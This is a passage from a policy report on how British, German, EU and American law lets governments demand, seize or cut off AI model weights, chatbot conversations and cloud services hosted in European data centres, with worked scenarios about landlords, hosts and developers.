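Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is the hardest case to judge. The Cologne lawyers would expect an American court to treat Amazon as controlling its German subsidiaries. Under German law, shareholders can instruct a private company's managers, but the managers don't have to obey an instruction to break the law, so they could refuse an order that violated EU rules. An American court might then punish the parent company, unless it accepted that Amazon couldn't obtain the data.

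### British warrants and notices

Britain's main surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, applies to "telecommunications operators", which it defines broadly enough to include companies that store or manage communications for users. CoreWeave and Google probably count, and a developer in California that serves British customers may too.

An interception warrant lets the authorities read messages, but an equipment interference warrant is more relevant to model weights because it lets them break into a computer to obtain communications or "any other information". An independent judicial commissioner normally has to approve the warrant, and operators must help where this is reasonably practicable. The authorities must also show that the warrant is necessary and proportionate for a purpose such as national security or fighting serious crime. It would be difficult to justify copying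 a friendly company's commercial model on those grounds.

The British government can also serve a notice requiring an operator to keep the ability to remove encryption the operator applied. Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from new British users in February 2025 after reportedly receiving such a notice. A developer that encrypts its own weights and holds the key is better protected than one that uses CoreWeave's encryption, though the government might then serve a notice on the developer.

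Police more often use ordinary search warrants under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. To get confidential business records, they usually need an order from a judge more senior than a magistrate. Officers can demand readable copies of computer data accessible from the premises. Under a separate law from 2000, the authorities can require anyone who holds an encryption key to decrypt the data or, in some cases, hand over the key.

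The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives them closer support from the security services and priority in emergency planning, but it creates no new power to demand data.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own business. The data centres at Crawley and Waltham Cross are both well above those thresholds. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents, with a first report due within 24 hours. Ministers could also order a regulated company to act against a national-security threat, possibly by disconnecting equipment.

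### An order served on the landlord at Crawley

Suppose that Sussex police are investigating a fraud and believe that the suspect planned it with a chatbot running at Crawley. They serve an order on the landlord, Digital Realty, for the suspect's conversations and a copy of the model. (They would have little reason to want the model, but it shows where the landlord's abilities end.)

Digital Realty could provide its own records, such as the contract with CoreWeave, electricity use, camera footage and any visitor logs. These might help police investigate a break-in, but they would not show what anyone had asked a chatbot.

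It could also let the police into the building and take them to CoreWeave's hall, though they would need a warrant that covered the hall. It might have no key to the cabinets, but the police could force the locks with the right warrant.

Police would gain little by seizing the servers, because unplugging them would clear the chips' memory and Digital Realty would have no key to any encrypted disks. They would also interrupt service for everyone else using those machines.

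If ordered to stop the service, Digital Realty could cut the tenant's power, but the suspect might not notice if the tenant had spare capacity elsewhere. The police would do much better to ask the company that sold the suspect the chatbot account.

The answer changes slightly if the order comes from the American government, because Digital Realty is based in Texas. The CLOUD Act probably wouldn't apply, since renting out space and power is not a computing service. Section 702 might, if the government had a valid directive and a court accepted that "access to equipment" covers a landlord and that the law extends to a building in England. Even then, Digital Realty could only provide access to the hall. An intelligence agency might find that useful, because its own technicians could then work on the equipment.

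### German and EU powers

German prosecutors can seize anything that may be important as evidence, and can search the premises of people who aren't suspects. A judge normally has to approve, though prosecutors can act first in an emergency. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that these rules allow prosecutors to take emails from a provider's server. The rules aren't limited to communications, so they can also cover model weights.

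Suppose Agile Robots accused a former employee of taking one of its models to a competitor, and the competitor also rented servers in Munich. Prosecutors could have a copy of the competitor's weights seized to compare the two models. They would go to T-Systems for the copy, and to the competitor if T-Systems couldn't decrypt it. They would need Polarise, which rents the building, only if T-Systems refused them entry.

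Since August 2026, prosecutors in most EU countries have also been able to send orders for electronic evidence directly to providers in other member states. The provider normally has ten days to reply, or eight hours in an emergency. A Spanish prosecutor could send an order to T-Systems without asking a German court to obtain the data.

Germany has stricter security duties for critical operators. The rules have classed data centres of 3.5 megawatts or more as critical, and the Munich site is due to reach 20 megawatts. Under the law that took effect in December 2025, operators must manage their risks and report serious incidents within 24 hours, with more detail within 72. The federal cybersecurity agency can inspect operators and order improvements, but its job is to protect the systems, not to collect customers' stored data.

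EU law also gives hosts some grounds for resisting foreign orders. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, but developers can't rely on it to protect model weights, which usually aren't treated as personal records. The EU Data Act may be more useful. Since September 2025, it has required cloud providers to guard non-personal data in the EU against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. Britain is outside both regimes but has its own version of the data-protection rules.

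Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories have to decide which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. The code's measures for unreleased model weights include encryption, limits on physical access and a register of every device and location where the weights are stored. Such a register would show whether a frontier model runs at Crawley, but developers don't have to publish it.

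The code doesn't entitle any government to a copy of the weights. Under the AI Act, however, the European Commission can demand information from a developer and access to a model for testing. It could ask for more than the normal customer interface, including source code and other technical access. The demand would go to the developer, wherever the model was running.

### Orders to stop or continue a service

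The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, whether the model is hosted in Munich or Virginia.

The American government can use sanctions and export controls to stop companies from serving particular customers or delivering technology. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after American sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court itself. European law can also cause customers abroad to lose service. In July 2025 Microsoft temporarily cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, after the EU sanctioned it.

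Server location gives little protection against such orders, for the same reason that it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. If the US government barred Anthropic from serving a bank in Vienna, the bank might breach its contract by continuing to use Claude, even if it had its own working copy.

Governments have fewer ways to keep a service running than to stop it. In 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of important decisions at the Chinese-owned chip maker Nexperia. A European government with a similar law might force an operator such as Noordrek to keep its servers on. But it would struggle to make a developer in California renew a licence or supply a new key. The developer would also have to obey any American order to stop.

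### The dispute over sovereignty claims

The Cologne opinion, which became public through a freedom-of-information request, makes the strongest case against the American providers. It concludes that American law can reach data stored in Germany through a German subsidiary if the American parent can obtain them. It adds that European companies with enough business in the United States may also be subject to American law.

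In June 2025, a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened.

Amazon makes a similar argument, saying that no request since it began reporting the figure in 2020 has led it to give the American government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. This is good evidence that such disclosures are rare, but it doesn't show that Amazon could refuse the next order. American law also allows companies to publish the number of secret national-security demands only in broad ranges.

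The Department of Justice argues that the CLOUD Act merely confirmed an old principle that many other countries follow. The department lists Britain, France, Ireland and Spain among the countries that claim the power to demand data stored abroad. The legal comparison is fair, but the French government has far fewer global cloud companies within its reach than the United States does, so the same principle gives it much less power.

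The lawyer Stefan Hessel and two colleagues argue that the theoretical risk of an American order doesn't make Microsoft 365 unlawful to use, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. They recommend a formal assessment where the risk is high. Other experts disagree. A customer who accepts Hessel's view of the law can still decide to keep a ministry's secret files elsewhere.

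Providers can also try to make themselves unable to comply by leaving the encryption key with the customer. The Cologne lawyers think the duty to disclose probably wouldn't apply then, but warn that American courts could punish a provider for failing to preserve evidence. That risk seems much greater for a company that locks itself out after an investigation begins than for one that never had the key. Leaving the key with the customer would protect prompts better than a European address would. It wouldn't protect the weights from an American order, because the developer would still have the original.
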